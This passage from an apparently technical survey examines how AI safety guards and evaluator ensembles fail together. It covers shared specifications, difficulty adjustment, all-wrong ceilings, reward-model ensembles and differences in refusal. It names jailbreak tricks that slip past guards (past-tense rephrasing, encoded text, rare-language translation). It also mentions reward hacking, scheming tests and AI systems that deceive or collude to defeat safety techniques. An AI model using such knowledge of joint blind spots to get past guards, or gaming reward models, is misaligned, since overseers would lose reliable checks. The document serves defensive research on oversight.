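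Ron and colleagues also trace most of the AI programs' errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis shows that the most common fault was a mistake in geometry, and the specification's text about circles is clear. They found real ambiguity only in conditions 3 and 10, where the specification lets programmers measure an angle in either direction. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison uses only six significant digits, so the two directions can give different answers close to a threshold. This ambiguity appears to explain just 10 of the 429 joint failures. The contest problems in Nogueira and colleagues' study were chosen for their precise wording, and programs still failed together, so clear instructions are not enough to make failures independent.

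Unclear specifications can still do a lot of harm, especially late in development. In a German experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused only 12 of 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing catches coding mistakes more easily than misreadings of the specification, and a tester working from the same specification may well misread it in the same way.

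An ambiguity in a specification doesn't always produce a joint failure, because readers may interpret it differently. In the reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland worked from a specification that caused all seven faults found when their programs were compared. Five of the faults affected only one program, and the other two affected two programs each.

Guards on a panel usually work from one written policy, which serves as the specification. Suppose it forbids "instructions for making weapons" and a user asks how medieval smiths forged swords. If one guard blocks the request and another allows it, the disagreement alerts the operator that the rule is unclear. If all the guards read the rule the same way, the operator gets no such warning. AI models may agree on an unclear rule more often than the reactor engineers did. In Kohli's test, for instance, nine models often agreed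 with each other about a pair of sentences when most people judged it differently.

The programming experiments can't measure failures caused by a hazard that the specification omits, because they check each program's output against a reference program that follows the same specification. Bishop warns that relying too much on diverse software may achieve only "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggests adding protection that works in a different way, as a nuclear plant has both shutdown rods and a concrete containment building. For an AI agent, that could mean denying it permission to delete certain files, which protects them even if the policy doesn't mention deletion.

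Giving each guard a separately written policy might also help, though there is little evidence for it. Shape of Code reports no known published study that isolates the effect of a shared specification. One early experiment used specifications in three languages, but Knight and Leveson note that the same person wrote all three, so an omission could easily have appeared in each. Policies by different authors could also conflict, and under an "any can block" rule each conflict would add false refusals.

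Other features of the experiments carry over less well to safety decisions. The inputs were random, so the shared fault in the AI programs appeared only about once in 2,400 inputs, but an attacker who discovered it could trigger it every time. Programmers can also generate many candidates and run tests to find one that works, while a guard panel has no comparable test for its verdicts. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2026) found that ten coding models together could solve up to 83% more problems than the best of them alone, if someone could always pick the right answer. Choosing the programs most like the others often selected a popular mistake, while choosing several dissimilar ones achieved up to 95% of the result possible with perfect selection.

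## How much shared failure remains after allowing for hard questions

Two programs that fail the same test may contain the same mistake, or the test may be so hard that most programs fail it. Similarly, the shared errors that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found in exam results could reflect hard questions rather than a particular fault common to models from different companies. Researchers have tried to settle this by estimating how hard each question is, then checking whether errors still coincide more often than difficulty alone would explain. The answer depends heavily on how they estimate difficulty.

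### Item-response adjustment

The usual method comes from the design of exams for people. Item response theory models the chance of a correct answer from the ability of the test taker and the properties of the question:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With $a_i = 1$, a model of ability 1 has an 84% chance of correctly answering a question with $d_i = 0$, and a 16% chance on a harder one with $d_i = -2$. Researchers estimate these numbers from a record of which models got which questions right.

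They then subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The difference is called the residual. A model with an 84% chance of answering correctly has a residual of 0.16 if it is right and −0.84 if it is wrong. If two models' residuals tend to rise and fall together over thousands of questions, the models share errors that ability and difficulty do not explain. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the estimated difficulties account for the overlap in the models' errors.

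The method also works on safety tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to 192 language models' answers to over 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They needed three abilities rather than one, and interpreted them as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. They also found 41 pairs of models whose abilities were too similar for a 40-question test to tell apart, yet these pairs typically disagreed on about 1,050 questions. Two models with similar safety profiles can therefore still fail on different requests, as a second guard must if it is to catch what the first misses.

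### How much of the shared error disappears

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied the adjustment to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Most models' errors were positively correlated before question difficulty was included. Including it shrank the correlations substantially, and some strongly positive ones became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their estimates of difficulty include how tempting each wrong option is. If every model chooses the same wrong option, the adjustment counts this as difficulty, although it may equally be a misconception that the models share.

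Zinner (2026) found an even larger drop in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper from Future Shock, a small research group. The paper analysed past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between two models, on Goel and colleagues' CAPA measure, was 0.498. After an item-response adjustment, the median correlation between two models' residuals was −0.018. Because these are different measures, the adjustment may not account for the whole drop. Only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had enough results in common to compare.

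Zinner then gave ten models the same 1,500 new questions. This time, a small positive dependence remained between models from different families (0.068, with an uncertainty range of 0.039 to 0.093). Even a small dependence matters when failures are rare. If 0.068 were the correlation between two checkers that each miss 10% of cases, both would miss the same case about 1.6% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

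The models that failed together mostly came from different vendors. Zinner clustered models by their failures and compared the clusters with model families, using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The index was 0.012 for the past results, which cover 127 models from six families, and −0.071 for the ten-model panel. The second figure is weak evidence because the panel has few pairs of models from the same family. Jo and colleagues, by contrast, found two clusters on the Hugging Face leaderboard that seemed to follow contributors and model families. Many entries there are modified copies of other models, which may explain the difference.

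### When a shared fault looks like a hard question

If researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, they can mistake a shared fault for a hard question. Suppose every model has learned the same false claim from the same websites. They all fail the questions about it, so the adjustment rates those questions as very hard and predicts that each model will fail. The residuals are then close to zero, and the results don't show the shared fault.

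Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing which models they analysed. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models' errors seemed almost unrelated. Correlations among those errors appeared as they added other companies' models. They also trained 40 random forests, an older kind of machine-learning program, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The forests seemed independent until Jo and colleagues added other kinds of program. If all language models share a fault, adding more language models to the sample may never reveal it.

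Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough adjustment for difficulty can account for any pattern of joint failure. Such an adjustment could group the questions by exactly which models fail on them and treat each group as a separate kind of difficulty. Within a group, each model either always fails or never fails, so no correlation can remain. They therefore advise researchers to use theory to decide what counts as ordinary difficulty, and then to check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

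A researcher can avoid some of this circularity by measuring difficulty without using the models. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who had answered each item to sort the items into three levels of difficulty. If the nine models had erred independently within each level, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes every link between the models except difficulty. The average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

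Measuring difficulty by human disagreement probably underestimates it, since a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model, while measuring it from the models' own answers can overestimate it. The two methods give such different results that the share of joint failure caused by difficulty remains uncertain. But questions that are easy for people and hard for models matter a great deal to a safety system, because a human reviewer could catch errors that the whole panel misses.

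### Difficulty explains joint misses without preventing them

A panel with an adjusted correlation of zero can still be unsafe. The two checkers in the first worked example each miss 2% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64. Within each group of cases their misses are independent, so the correlation is zero after a perfect adjustment for difficulty. Yet both checkers miss the same 6.8% of harmful cases, compared with the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, because each misses most of the hard cases. The programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model fail together more often than independence would predict for the same reason.

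An operator therefore needs the unadjusted figures to know how much protection a second model provides. Gorbett and colleagues calculated one such figure, the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. In their true-or-false test, this share averaged 39% or 43%, depending on the type of probe. The second model accepted the rest of the false claims that the first had accepted, whether because the claims were hard or because the models shared a fault.

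The adjusted figures still help an operator decide what to do about joint failures. If a few models share an unusual fault, replacing one of them with a model that lacks it should help. If the cases are hard for every available model, another model of the same kind will probably miss them too, and the operator needs better members, human review or a different method of checking. "Hard" here means hard for the models in the sample, so a different method may still catch these cases. In Yang's tests, for example, fixed text-matching rules caught nearly 90% of the dangerous actions that a language-model judge missed.

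### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

For two checkers, the separate miss rates and the correlation between their errors determine exactly how often both fail. With three or more, the miss rates and all the pairwise correlations together don't determine how often every checker fails. Chen gives an example with three models that are each wrong half the time. Here are two such panels, each facing four equally common types of question.

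| Share of questions | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | All three |
| 25% | Models 1 and 2 | Model 3 only |
| 25% | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 only |
| 25% | Models 2 and 3 | Model 1 only |

In both panels, any two models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, just as two independent models would be, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet the all-wrong rate is 0 in panel A and 1/4 in panel B, compared with 1/8 for three fully independent models. Kohli's number of effective votes depends only on the average pairwise correlation, so it would be three in all three cases.

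The best decision rule also differs between the panels. If the models are guards and the questions are harmful requests, letting any model block a request stops every request in panel A, while majority vote lets 75% through. In panel B, both rules let 25% through. A designer who knew only the pairwise correlations could not tell which panel they had.

### The all-wrong rate sets a ceiling

The all-wrong rate matters because no system that returns one member's answer can be right when every member is wrong. If $\beta$ is the all-wrong rate, then

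$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta.$$

This limit applies to routers, cascades and votes, however well they select an answer, but not to a system that writes a new answer from the members' work. When any member of a guard panel can block a request, the panel's miss rate equals the all-wrong rate on harmful requests.

Chen measured the rate in a study published in June 2026. Its largest test used 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

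| Test | Models | Every model wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–2.8% |

All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of the mathematics questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Chen also calculated the all-wrong rate that the pairwise correlations would predict. The calculation gives each model a hidden score on each question and counts the model as wrong when the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a normal distribution, with correlations that match the measured ones for every pair of models. The predicted rate was 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. On the programming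 problems, the observed rate was 1.7 times the predicted rate.

The prediction falls short because some questions defeat nearly every model at once. Suppose 5% of questions defeat all models, and each model independently fails on 10% of the rest. The all-wrong rate for $m$ models is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^m,$$

which is 5.95% for two models, 5.1% for three and never less than 5%. A normal distribution fitted to the pairs gives the right figure for two models, but its prediction keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows. Chen found the same pattern in random subsets of the 67 models. A simpler version of the prediction, with one correlation for all pairs, was accurate for two models and about 2.5 times too low for all 67. For a panel of three or four guards, the error may be much smaller.

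The mathematics result depends on few questions, because the pairwise prediction is about 8 all-wrong questions and the observed count is only about 9 higher. A mistake in the answer key marks every correct answer wrong, and Chen's automatic grading sometimes penalised long-winded answers. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for models of this generation, so grading faults could explain part of the excess. The programming result is less open to this objection because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. However, its five joint failures are too few for a precise estimate.

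The free-response science result depends on how strictly the answers are marked. Five language models judged the answers. The number of questions that every model failed was 3 out of 79 when one judge's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and 19 when all five had to approve. Chen also had to leave out many questions because some models gave no complete answer to them. These questions were harder than average, so the true rate of shared failure is probably higher than 12.7%.

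Guards, like the models that took the multiple-choice test, have few possible answers, but this may not keep them from all being wrong on the same request. Three guards have fewer chances of a lucky guess than 52 models, and a guard that doesn't recognise a disguised request will probably call it safe instead of guessing. Kohli's nine models had only three answers to choose from, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

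A low all-wrong rate doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. When models answered incorrectly, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option, so the shared wrong answer often won the vote. An "any can block" rule would avoid this problem for guards, but it would cause more false refusals.

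### Shared inputs can raise the all-wrong rate

The way an operator connects the members can also make them fail together. Zinner (2026) tested this in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* by asking eight models to find errors, such as faulty arithmetic, in records and tasks and to supply an exact correction for each. The models either all received the same corrupted version of an item or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool.

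| | Separate versions | Same version |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four models failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight models failed | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The average hardly changed, but the number of items on which all eight models failed rose from 77 to 117 out of 1,677. An operator who monitored only each model's failure rate would have missed this increase. The result is tentative, because Zinner made these comparisons after the planned analysis and the study did not meet its own standard for confirmation. The task was also strict, so a model that gave the right final answer could still fail because it had not written out the required correction.

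Zinner's earlier working paper found a larger effect from severely conflicting instructions, which made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. Shared false evidence modestly increased joint failures in an older group of models, but the results for a newer group were too imprecise to establish any change. Zinner also predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would reduce joint failures more than replacing a model would. Two tests contradicted this, although each replacement changed other parts of the set-up as well as the vendor.

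### A bound the designer can compute beforehand

A designer can estimate the ceiling before building a router or choosing a voting rule. The first step is to run every member on $n$ cases with known answers, using the same instructions and sources as the finished system, and count the $k$ cases on which all of them fail. If the cases are a random sample of those the system will meet, the Clopper–Pearson method turns this count into a bound, with no assumption about how the members' errors are related. The lower bound $\beta_{\text{lo}}$ is the all-wrong rate at which $k$ or more joint failures would occur only 5% of the time:

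$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\beta_{\text{lo}}^{\,i}(1-\beta_{\text{lo}})^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For Chen's 17 failures in 330 mathematics questions, $\beta_{\text{lo}}$ is about 3.3%. The designer can be 95% confident that no router, vote or other way of choosing among these models' answers would exceed 96.7% accuracy on similar questions. If the system has to be 99% accurate, the designer needs different models.

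To show that a guard panel is safe enough, the designer needs an upper bound instead. If a test of $n$ harmful requests produces no joint misses, the highest all-wrong rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-\beta_{\text{hi}})^n = 0.05,$$

which makes $\beta_{\text{hi}}$ roughly $3/n$. Showing that at most 1% of harmful requests get past every guard therefore takes 299 test requests without a single joint miss. Three independent guards that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%, and a designer who wanted to confirm that figure for a real panel would need about 3,000.

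## Which differences between models matter

A designer choosing from 38 models could build 501,942 different panels of five, and testing even one properly may take thousands of labelled cases. It would help to know in advance which differences between two models make them fail on different cases. Few experiments isolate the effect of a single difference, because models from two companies usually differ in training data, architecture, size and safety training at once.

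### Vendor and model family

The easiest way to vary the models is to add a second vendor. In Kim and colleagues' regression and in Chen's later tests, a change of company or family reduced shared errors only slightly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) reports a larger difference when twelve models judged whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On general-knowledge questions, it was about 0.8 within a family and 0.6 to 0.7 across families.

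These are correlations between hidden scores, which Chen used to predict the all-wrong rate, and they are higher than correlations between the errors themselves. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on about 12% when the hidden correlation is 0.75, about 8% when it is 0.45, and 4% when the models are independent.

Turkmen and colleagues also work out how far a very large panel could get. Suppose every model has accuracy $\alpha$ and every pair has the same hidden correlation $\rho$. Even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, would still be wrong at a rate of

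$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For models that are 80% accurate, this floor is 16.6% at a correlation of 0.75 and 10.5% at 0.45. An enormous same-family panel would thus remove about a sixth of a single model's errors, and an enormous mixed one not quite half.

The advantage of mixing vendors may be smaller than the medical test suggests. Ten of its eleven same-family pairs were pairs of OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. The high correlation within families may be due more to how closely related these models are than to their shared vendor.

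### Architecture and size

There is almost no direct evidence on whether differences in architecture matter. In Kim and colleagues' regression, models with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answers more often, but many of the models were modified copies of one another, so those with the same architecture often came from the same original model. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* argues that architecture matters little, because four models with different designs made the same errors about writing systems, but it did not control for other differences between them. A proper test would be to train two models with different architectures on the same text and count the harmful requests that both miss, but no such test seems to exist.

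The evidence on size is nearly as limited. In the same regression, models of similar size shared more errors. This is weak support for pairing a large model with a small one, because smaller models are usually less accurate, and many of their disagreements with large models are their own mistakes. Separating the effect of size from that of accuracy would require comparing large and small models that are equally accurate.

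### Pretraining

The best-controlled evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. This evidence comes from reward models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use these scores to train a main model, which can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if, when one member scores a bad answer too high, the others still score it low.

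Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of a shared body of text that each copy read. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times on each task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

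The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when they had to pick the best of 16 outputs from another model, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and they also tended to overrate the same outputs. The gap persisted in the largest models.

This also held for ensembles of five. When the largest reward models chose among candidate summaries, the chosen summary beat an unselected one from the same summarising model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with one that had different pretraining seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it could have shared the members' errors, but a separate judge, Google's PaLM 2, also favoured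 the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. On a second task, helpful conversation, PaLM 2's judgements showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

All five reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. Main models trained for helpfulness began to put about half their answers in list form, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data used it. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All five reward models gave these changes high scores, probably because they extrapolated in the same way to text unlike their training data. They were trained on different samples of the same kind of text.

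Later work explains why an ensemble can't detect such errors by itself. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's scoring error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own. With $J$ judges whose own parts are independent and equally large,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

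Averaging reduces only the second part of the error. If both parts have the same variance, averaging five judges cuts the total variance by 40%, and no number of judges can cut it by more than half. Disagreement doesn't depend on $c$, so the judges can agree closely on an answer they all badly overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part can't be determined from the judges' scores alone without further assumptions. An operator needs some outside measure of quality, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer.

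Averaging several judges gave a small measured benefit. Five judges picked among 32 answers that a small model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average of all five picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. Whether judges from different families do better than judges from one family remains open, because both two-judge panels in the experiment that could have compared them came from a single family.

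*Alignment Tampering* (2026) offers tentative evidence that the source of a reward model matters more than how it is trained. One reward model had learned to favor answers containing the word "AI" over similar answers without it, and did so 76.9% of the time. The bias persisted under three methods meant to make reward models more robust, one of which averages the weights of several models. Four reward models from outside the experiment more often favored the answer without the word. They differed from the biased model in several ways, so the result can't be attributed specifically to their training data.

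### Safety training

Competing companies may train their models separately but by similar techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. Three of the seven they considered fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF);
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model gives the feedback by following written principles;
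- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

The other four are debate, in which two models argue before a judge; representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly; Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals; and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models and trains the next model on the combined work.

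The table's columns are the seven conditions for failure. "Cost" means that developers won't or can't spend the money or give up the performance that safety requires. "Leaps" are extreme or sudden gains in capability. "Deception" means that, from early in training, models behave well only for show. "Collusion" means that AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique. "Spillover" is emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas. "Hard judging" means that checking work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means that good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere. "Yes" marks a technique that is prone to fail under that condition.

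| | Cost | Leaps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Hard judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
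| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. A panel of models trained with these techniques could therefore share five weaknesses even if each model came from a different company. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no weaknesses, but Scientist AI would probably be so much less capable than ordinary models that companies would have little reason to adopt it.

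The entries are Dung and Mai's informed judgement, mostly without measurements, and some are debatable even by their own account. In their discussion, they describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. They also treat leaps as a definite weakness of Scientist AI in the discussion but leave this unclear in the table. In addition, models that share a weakness may fail on different requests. Two models might both generalise badly from RLHF, but one might help with disguised chemistry questions while the other leaks passwords. Settling this would require giving copies of one base model different safety training and counting the harmful requests that each pair missed. There seems to be no such published experiment.

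### Refusal policy

Differences in what models refuse are much easier to observe. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. On questions that tend to draw false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements.

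Another test gave the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The two Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. o3 resisted those better and failed mainly on encoded text, a few translations into rare languages, and combinations of tricks. A panel of Claude and o3 might therefore catch more disguised requests than either alone. But the past-tense trick worked even more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than on Claude, so pairing one of them with Claude would add a second vendor but leave the same weakness.

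In its half of the exercise, Anthropic also found large differences between OpenAI's own models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust model, while o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. Differences in overall scores can mislead, because automatic graders often marked a polite redirection as a failure. OpenAI attributes most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on the 60 questions to such errors.

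More recent models differ even more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a risky pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most dangerous organisms. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider predicted refusal, but the provider's country didn't. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, with a wide uncertainty range of about 6 to 78 times after allowing for the small number of models.

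Much of that difference may come from filters around the models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, so Weidener and colleagues attributed them to the service they used to access the models. When they changed the instructions that preceded the request, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models they tested and by 27 to 87 points for other companies' models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also separates refusals that a model writes from cases in which the service returns no text. The models with downloadable weights, and most of OpenAI's, had no cases of the second kind. An operator who puts two Claude models on a panel through the same service may therefore get the same filter's decision twice.

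Two models can have very different refusal rates and still block no more harmful requests together than the stricter one blocks alone. Suppose one refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the other refuses 30 of those same 90. If either model can block a request, the pair still stops only 90. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. On those requests, Gemini could add very little to a panel that already included a GPT or Claude model.

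A model's refusal rate is also a poor guide to how well it tells risky requests from harmless ones. In the protein test, Grok 4.20 was best at telling them apart, scoring 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it ranked seventh by refusal rate.

Models from different vendors also refuse in different ways. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models in nine scenes in which a user pushed them to give way. Models from the same vendor tended to share habits such as naming the user's feelings, warning, or offering an alternative. Newer models held their position more often than older ones. Two models can sound different and still give way on the same request, so differences in style are weak evidence that the models fail on different requests.

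*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models' refusals differed by subject. OpenAI's models more often gave flat refusals on chemical risks, while Claude Opus 4 refused far more on biology because of added classifiers. The study used requests chosen because models disagreed about them, so its results can't show how often models disagree on ordinary traffic.

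All these comparisons record how a model responds to a user's request. A guard instead labels requests as safe or unsafe, and a model that would answer a dangerous question might still label it correctly.

### Reasoning style

Many models can either answer at once or first write out a chain of reasoning. Switching this reasoning on or off changes how a model reasons without changing its weights. OpenAI did this with the Claude models, and the effect depended on the test. When the models played a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer, however much the student pleaded, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with it. Opus 4 also did worse with reasoning than without it on tests of scheming, in which a model might deceive people to reach a goal.

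Reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences. Even the cleaner comparisons report only how often each mode fails. A designer needs to know whether the two modes fail on different cases, which nobody seems to have published. If they do, running one model in both modes would be an easy way to add a second member to an ensemble. The closest evidence is discouraging, because when Nogueira and colleagues asked a single model to solve programming problems in different styles, voting gained almost nothing from the variety.

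### How well two models' answers compress together

An alternative to these labels is to compare what the models write. Tieman and Markou do this with a compression program, which shortens a file by exploiting its patterns. If two answers follow similar patterns, the program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. Writing $C(x)$ for the compressed length of answer $x$ and $C(xy)$ for that of the two joined together, the distance between them is

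$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}.$$

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 900 bytes together, they have nothing in common that the program can use, and the distance is 1. If they compress to 700, the distance is 0.6.

The raw distance also depends on the length of the answers and the characters they contain, which may reflect only formatting and vocabulary. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffle the bytes of each answer 20 times, which keeps the length and mix of characters but destroys their order. They then use a regression to predict each pair's real distance from its shuffled distance. The score is the real distance minus the predicted one, so a positive score means that two models' answers are further apart than length and characters would predict.

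The correction can distinguish between pairs of models with nearly equal raw distances. Two pairs had raw distances of 0.675 and 0.678. One pair wrote short titles with closely matching structure and had a corrected score of −0.047. The other expressed the same meaning but elaborated it differently, and scored +0.013. Across all the models, greater raw distance went with slightly more shared wrong answers, while a higher corrected score went with fewer.

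To calculate the scores, the researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, about 190,000 in all. They then had the same models answer questions from ten benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to graduate-level science, five times each. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, correcting for wrong answers that other models also tended to choose.

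They compared the score with a measure of difference in meaning, which uses another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. The table gives average rank correlations with shared wrong answers. A negative figure means that models that differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers.

| | With accuracy held fixed | With accuracy and the other measure held fixed |
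|---|---|---|
| Compression score | −0.148 | −0.216 |
| Difference in meaning | −0.019 | +0.160 |

The correlation of −0.216 has a 95% range of −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly so on only four. The effect is modest, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. Differences in the meaning of what models expressed did not predict fewer shared errors.

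Part of the score's advantage came from a weak measure of meaning. With two better measures, the relation weakened from −0.216 to −0.128 and −0.106. But when Tieman and Markou removed each model's general tendencies to isolate what was particular to a pair, the relation was stronger, between −0.25 and −0.34, and held up under all three measures. The result also depends on the compression program, and weakens with common ones such as gzip.

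They then ranked all 501,942 possible panels of five by how varied the members were on the score, and compared the top 200 with equally accurate panels. Under majority vote, the varied panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than the others (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7) and slightly more correct ones (72.4, compared with 71.6). On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. Choosing panels by difference in meaning removed fewer wrong answers.

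For guards that can each block a request, the more relevant figure is how often all five members were wrong, which fell by only 0.39 per 100 questions, with a range of 0.05 to 0.72. Most of the benefit came from reducing how often a majority was wrong.

Because the method needs no answer key, a designer could collect ordinary answers from a few dozen models, shortlist the pairs whose answers compress together worst, and test only those pairs on labelled cases. It is unknown whether the score also predicts how often both models in a pair miss the same harmful request, since all ten benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning.

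### Choosing members by what they add

A designer who does have labelled cases can select members more directly. Turkmen and colleagues start with the model whose answers reveal most about the truth. At each later step they add the model whose answer would reveal most beyond what the chosen members' answers already do. Writing $Y$ for the truth, $X_j$ for the candidate's answer, $X_S$ for the answers of the members chosen so far, and $E$ for the corresponding errors, the gain is

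$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on true and false statements. The first term raises a candidate's score for accuracy, and the second lowers it for repeating answers the panel already gives. The third raises it for any predictable link between the candidate's errors and the panel's. For example, if two models are never wrong together, any answer they agree on must be right. When errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models, so this method can improve on that choice only when errors are linked.

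One example is the true medical statement that axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, is both "antegrade and retrograde" (it runs in both directions). A panel of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Llama models, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right by three votes to one. A panel of the strongest models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got it wrong because most of its GPT models made the same mistake.

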